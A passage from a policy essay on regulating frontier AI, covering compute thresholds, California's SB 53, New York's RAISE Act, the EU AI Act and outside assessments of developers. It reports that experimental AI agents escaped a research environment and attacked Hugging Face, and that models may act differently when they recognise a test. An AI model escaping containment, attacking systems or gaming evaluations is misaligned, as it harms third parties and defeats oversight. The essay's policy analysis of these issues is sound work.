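All of this assumes that the First Amendment covers what a chatbot writes, which the Supreme Court has not decided. *Chiles* refers to the right of "every individual" to choose how to speak, but a language model is not an individual, and its developer has usually never seen the sentence a particular user receives.

A developer can reply that it chose the training data, wrote the instructions and shaped the model's manner, much as a publisher shapes a magazine. This argument is most convincing where the developer made a deliberate choice, such as training a model to encourage anxious users to face their fears, and least convincing where the output was a mistake. A company that argues in one case that a false licence number was its protected expression may find it harder to deny responsibility for that number in another.

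The user's rights may be a better basis for free-speech protection. Americans have a constitutional right to receive information, and that right does not obviously depend on who or what produced the information. An adult in Illinois who wants to talk to Ash could argue that the state is keeping them from reading lawful text. Under the reasoning in Jackson's dissent, this interest would carry less weight in medicine, because patients cannot easily judge treatments.

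In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, considered these arguments in a suit against Character Technologies over a teenager's suicide. She let the company assert its users' free-speech rights but was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that its chatbot's output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court considered the question.

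## Frontier models: developers' statements, compute thresholds and tested capabilities

In regulating frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time, the EU, California and New York look first at how much computation the developer used to train the model. A developer's position under these laws is the same whether it calls its model a doctor, an assistant or a research preview. The question of whether a chatbot's reply is speech mostly doesn't arise, because the duties can apply before a model has answered anybody.

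That makes the trigger depend on what the model can do. But once a law covers a model, many of the developer's duties consist of writing about it. The developer says which capabilities would be dangerous, decides whether the model has them and publishes the result, so the law still relies heavily on the developer's own claims.

### Which models the laws cover

The European Commission's *Article 51* gives the text of the EU AI Act's rule as of 27 July 2026. A general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with technical tools such as benchmarks. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that a computer performs. Under the EU AI Act's *Chapter V*, classification works as follows:

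1. A developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will.
2. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.
3. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument.
4. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the number of parameters and the size of the training data, which the EU AI Act's *Annex XIII* lists.

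A developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its compute threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. The heaviest duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue.

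New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would originally have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. New York now uses California's test for models. Developers count as large based on their revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

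| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Role of the threshold | Creates a presumption | Defines a frontier model | Defines a frontier model |
| Revenue test for the heaviest duties | No | Yes | Yes |
| Applies from | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The second row matters in a dispute. In California, a developer whose model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train cannot avoid the law by showing that the model is harmless, and the state cannot apply the law to a model that took 9 × 10²⁵ by showing that it is dangerous. In the EU, either argument could succeed.

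New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will enforce the RAISE Act and write detailed rules under it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois has also passed a frontier model law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two states' laws.

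The federal government has tried to discourage such laws but does not appear to have overridden them. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the agencies would need the courts or Congress to act. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) noted in March that there was still no federal legislation. In November, *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, described the federal government as still grappling with the questions that SB 53 addresses.

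### Estimating a model's training compute

Developers often keep their training compute secret, but outsiders can estimate it from two other numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computer multiplies each parameter by another number and adds the result to a total, which takes two operations. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more.

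Suppose a model has 500 billion parameters (5 × 10¹¹) and its developer trains it on 15 trillion tokens (1.5 × 10¹³):

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations

This amount of compute is four and a half times the EU threshold but less than half of California's. The developer would have to notify the European Commission, but the model would not be a frontier model under SB 53. To cross California's threshold, the developer would have to train the same model on more than about 33 trillion tokens.

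The formula covers only the first long stage of training, but SB 53 also counts later stages, such as reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on tasks. If the developer used another 6 × 10²⁵ operations on these stages, the total would be 1.05 × 10²⁶, just above California's threshold.

The amount of computation also depends on how many parameters the model uses for each token, and many large models use only some of them. If this one used a tenth of its parameters, the first stage would take about 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below even the EU threshold, though the developer could still advertise a model with 500 billion parameters.

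### Why compute is only a proxy

Compute is a convenient measure for regulators. Developers plan and pay for it in advance, so they can tell before training starts whether a law will apply, whereas nobody can test a model's capabilities until it is at least partly trained. Two engineers who count the operations in the same training run should also get similar answers.

But the operations themselves are harmless, so a compute threshold is useful only if models that take more computation to train are also more dangerous. This relationship weakens as training becomes more efficient. If developers needed half as much computation each year to reach the same performance, the model in the example would take 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations after one year, 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two and 5.6 × 10²⁴ after three. A developer could then build an equally capable model without reaching the EU threshold.

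Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", for example because algorithms or hardware have improved. It isn't clear whether the threshold should then be lowered or raised. Lowering it would keep today's dangerous capabilities covered as models need less compute to reach them. The rule would stay focused on the most advanced models if the threshold were raised, but a model that was worrying in 2026 might then be exempt in 2029 even though it had become no safer.

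California has less flexibility. A draft of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covered, but lawmakers removed that power, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. Instead, the state's technology department makes annual recommendations, which the legislature can ignore. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) states that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk, and that this may require another law.

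Training compute also excludes the computation done when people use the model. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, or 10¹² for the model in the example. A short answer of 1,000 tokens would take 10¹⁵ operations, while a million tokens of work on a hard problem would take 10¹⁸. The longer attempt may succeed where the short one fails, but the model's training compute is the same in both cases.

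A model's most dangerous user may be its own developer, because a developer can often afford to let the model work on a task for far longer than customers can. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough estimate that AI companies can run their models with about 10,000 times as much computation as the public can.

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) acknowledges that models below the compute threshold may pose systemic risks because of their reach or scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. The Commission can designate such a model only if it knows the model exists.

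### What developers decide for themselves

The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires a large frontier developer to write, follow and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. This is the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must describe the capability levels that would worry the developer, which the state does not set, and how the developer tests for them.

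Before releasing a new frontier model, the developer must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessment. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires it to send the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, but the public doesn't see these summaries.

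The law prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers are also liable for false statements about whether they comply with their frameworks, and for failing to comply. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025) sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

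Under SB 53, a company can be fined for leaving out a safeguard it promised in its framework, even if it never repeats the promise. In the AI washing cases, by contrast, a company could comply by deleting the false claim. But SB 53 lets companies choose what to promise, and a company can later make its framework vaguer as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

Lawmakers removed the bill's requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They also reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a California Assembly committee analysis that calls the bill's approach "very light-touch". The ban on false statements exempts statements that a developer makes reasonably and in good faith.

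A reader of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, objected that liability for false statements gives companies a reason not to discuss catastrophic risk at all. The objection is somewhat persuasive for interviews and blog posts, which are voluntary, but less so for the frameworks and risk reports that large developers must publish. A company worried about liability could still fill those documents with generalities.

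Singer and colleagues defend the approach as "trust but verify". Companies know most about their models, so the law lets them design their own practices and gives the state some means of checking what they say. The report says that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, so the state may not yet be able to verify much. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the report, has since joined Anthropic.

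### A dispute over OpenAI's own wording

The first public allegation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's newly released coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the safeguards the framework required at that level, which were meant to stop a model from deceiving people or hiding its abilities.

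OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its meaning in the safety report published with the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy, so it had relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment.

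OpenAI therefore wrote the rule, interpreted it, chose the tests and decided the result. If a court accepted a clarification published on the day of release, a developer could meet its commitments by redefining them, as the boilerplate objection predicts. It would be fairer to make companies settle ambiguous wording before they test the model.

The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No court appears to have ruled on the allegation.

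### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code. OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents that should have been confined to a research environment.

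Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack. The law requires a developer to report a loss of control over a frontier model only if it causes death or bodily injury. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called the gap a mistake.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He announced a lawsuit on 15 November (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

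In the suit, the state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by describing its testing environments as secure and closely monitored, and endangered the public by running dangerous models in an environment with known weaknesses. It also says that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These allegations are unproven. The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Nuisance law could matter most for behaviour, because a court can order a company to end a danger, whereas correcting a misleading blog post would leave the danger in place.

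### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, has checked several of Anthropic's statements about how much AI is speeding up AI research. Faster research is a potential danger because new capabilities might arrive before anyone has worked out how to control them. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about this speedup, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and badly framed questions.

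In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covered the subject again, under a revised threshold for the automation of AI research. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less confident private version, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

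METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, along with a larger assessment of research at Anthropic.

For that assessment, METR spent eleven weeks inside the company with a team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time employees. The researchers conducted about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staff numbers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their main measure was an index that combines many benchmark scores. They compared how fast Anthropic's models had risen on the index since October 2025 with how fast they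 had risen between March 2024 and then:

| Estimate | Recent pace compared with earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

If Anthropic's models had previously gained 10 points a year, the main estimate would mean that they now gain 19. METR suggested two possible reasons why the figure was lower when other developers were included. The earlier scores of Anthropic's models may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Overall, METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

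METR also guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple calculation, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). So a rule that applied at twice the earlier pace could give different results depending on whether it counted all the acceleration or only AI's share.

Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on its observations of current ones. According to Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra of METR had already written that the threshold seemed to have been crossed.

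SB 53 would probably not have prevented the August wording. A factor of 1.97 is less than 2, so the state could hardly call the wording false. To call it misleading, the state would have to show that the difference between "less than two" and "roughly two" was material, and Anthropic could say it chose the words in good faith. Readers still had good reason to want the private version, because a company just below its own threshold may need to act very soon.

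#### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the assessment, Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could help other developers progress faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely and reveal whether they depended on redacted evidence.

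Anthropic's reason is serious because publishing a faster way to build AI could worsen the risk that METR was investigating. But it creates a problem for any system that depends on public disclosure, because developers have the best reason to keep secret the evidence that they have found ways to accelerate their research. A regulator bound by confidentiality could examine that evidence without passing it to competitors. Kelsey Piper, a journalist whom Mowshowitz cites, has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

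METR has had much less access on other occasions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly from information supplied by Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and Anthropic could edit METR's summary. The company being assessed can currently set the terms of an outside assessment, and those terms can limit the assessment's independence.

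### One model sold as two products

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, says that they are the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. A rule might treat them as one thing or two, depending on what it measures:

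| What a rule might measure | Do Fable and Mythos differ? |
|---|---|
| Training compute | No |
| What the model can do without safeguards | No |
| What a customer can get the product to do | Yes |
| Who is allowed to use it | Yes |
| What a thief would get by stealing the model | No |

A compute threshold applies to the model, so it treats the two products alike. This makes sense for duties such as protecting the model from theft or containing it during research. A thief who copied the model could ignore either product's rules.

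It makes less sense for duties about customers. A hospital laboratory with approved access to Mythos presents a different risk from an anonymous Fable user, and the same test could give different results on the two products. If a regulator tested only Fable, a refusal to write an attack program would be evidence that the safeguards worked that time, but not that the model could not write one.

A rule that covered only finished products would also have missed the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents ran on experimental models OpenAI had not released. According to California's complaint, OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes some safeguards while it trains and tests models. The state would need authority over models that have not left the company as well as the products that customers buy.

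Dividing the duties is probably best. Security, containment and tests of dangerous capabilities would apply to the underlying model, and tests of safeguards and checks on customers would apply to each product. A developer that offered a third version with weaker safeguards would have to test those safeguards but not repeat every test of the model.

### The limits of capability tests

Testing capabilities directly would avoid many of the problems with compute thresholds, but tests can become outdated within months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Once the best models get nearly every question right, a test can no longer distinguish between them. Writing harder tasks takes time, especially if skilled people have to attempt them first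 to gauge their difficulty. If a law named a particular benchmark, the law could soon cover almost every new model, or the benchmark could provide no information about the strongest ones.

The result also depends on how hard the testers try. They can give a model better tools, more time, clearer instructions or more attempts. METR had only ten business days of access to test Mythos 5.1 itself, while a determined attacker might have months.

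Repeated testing matters because even a rare success can cause harm. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task in 1% of attempts. The chance that it will fail 20 times in a row is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so a test of 20 attempts would usually miss this ability. Testers would need about 300 attempts to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%. An attacker who can run the model thousands of times would almost certainly succeed at least once.

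Even thorough testing may produce results that do not match a model's behaviour in use. Some models behave differently when they recognise a test, and Anthropic lists undetected test awareness among the limitations of its August risk assessment. Tests may also omit the long conversations, unfamiliar tools and other agents that models encounter in ordinary use.

These problems mostly make tests miss dangers, so a good safety score deserves less confidence than a bad one. Testers who get a model to break into a well-defended computer have shown that it can, but a failed attempt shows only that they did not manage it with the methods and time they had. A law could therefore let a dangerous result trigger duties at once, while requiring more evidence before a developer could use a reassuring result to avoid them.

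Published test results, like other labels based on measurement, can give a developer a reason to improve its product, but that reason is weaker if the developer also chooses the test.

### Regulating uses or companies instead

The main alternative to classifying models is to regulate particular uses. Most harm depends on what someone does with a model, so a small model connected to a hospital's drug pump may be more dangerous than a large one that writes advertisements. Rules about use can also draw on existing expertise, since medical regulators already know how to judge a dosing error. These rules apply however much a model cost to train, so gains in training efficiency do not weaken them.

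Rules on use are less suitable for harms that begin inside a developer's company or spread too fast for a regulator to respond. The agents reached Hugging Face without anyone having to sell or misuse a product. Waiting for a harmful use also makes little sense if the first one could kill thousands of people. And when a fault in a general-purpose model affects all of its many uses, the developer may be the only company able to fix it.

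Another option is to regulate the company. The security of a developer's computers, the independence of its safety staff and its willingness to stop a risky experiment affect every model it builds. A company-wide rule could cover unreleased models and would not need a new threshold whenever training became more efficient. It could also apply to a developer that divided its work among several models, each just below the compute limit.

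SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act already combine the two approaches, using compute to identify models and revenue to identify large developers. But revenue is a poor proxy for danger too. A start-up could raise several billion dollars and train a frontier model before it had sold anything. SB 53 would require it to publish a report when it released the model and would forbid it from misleading people about catastrophic risk, but it would not have to publish a safety framework until its revenue passed $500 million. Spending on AI research would be a better test for such a company, though accountants might disagree about what to include.

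AEI's John Bailey argues that regulation should start with mandatory transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. California may already be moving beyond transparency. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports that Attorney General Bonta and a state senator have proposed "speed limits" on AI development. Such limits would regulate how fast a company develops AI, and a company could not meet them by rewriting its safety framework.
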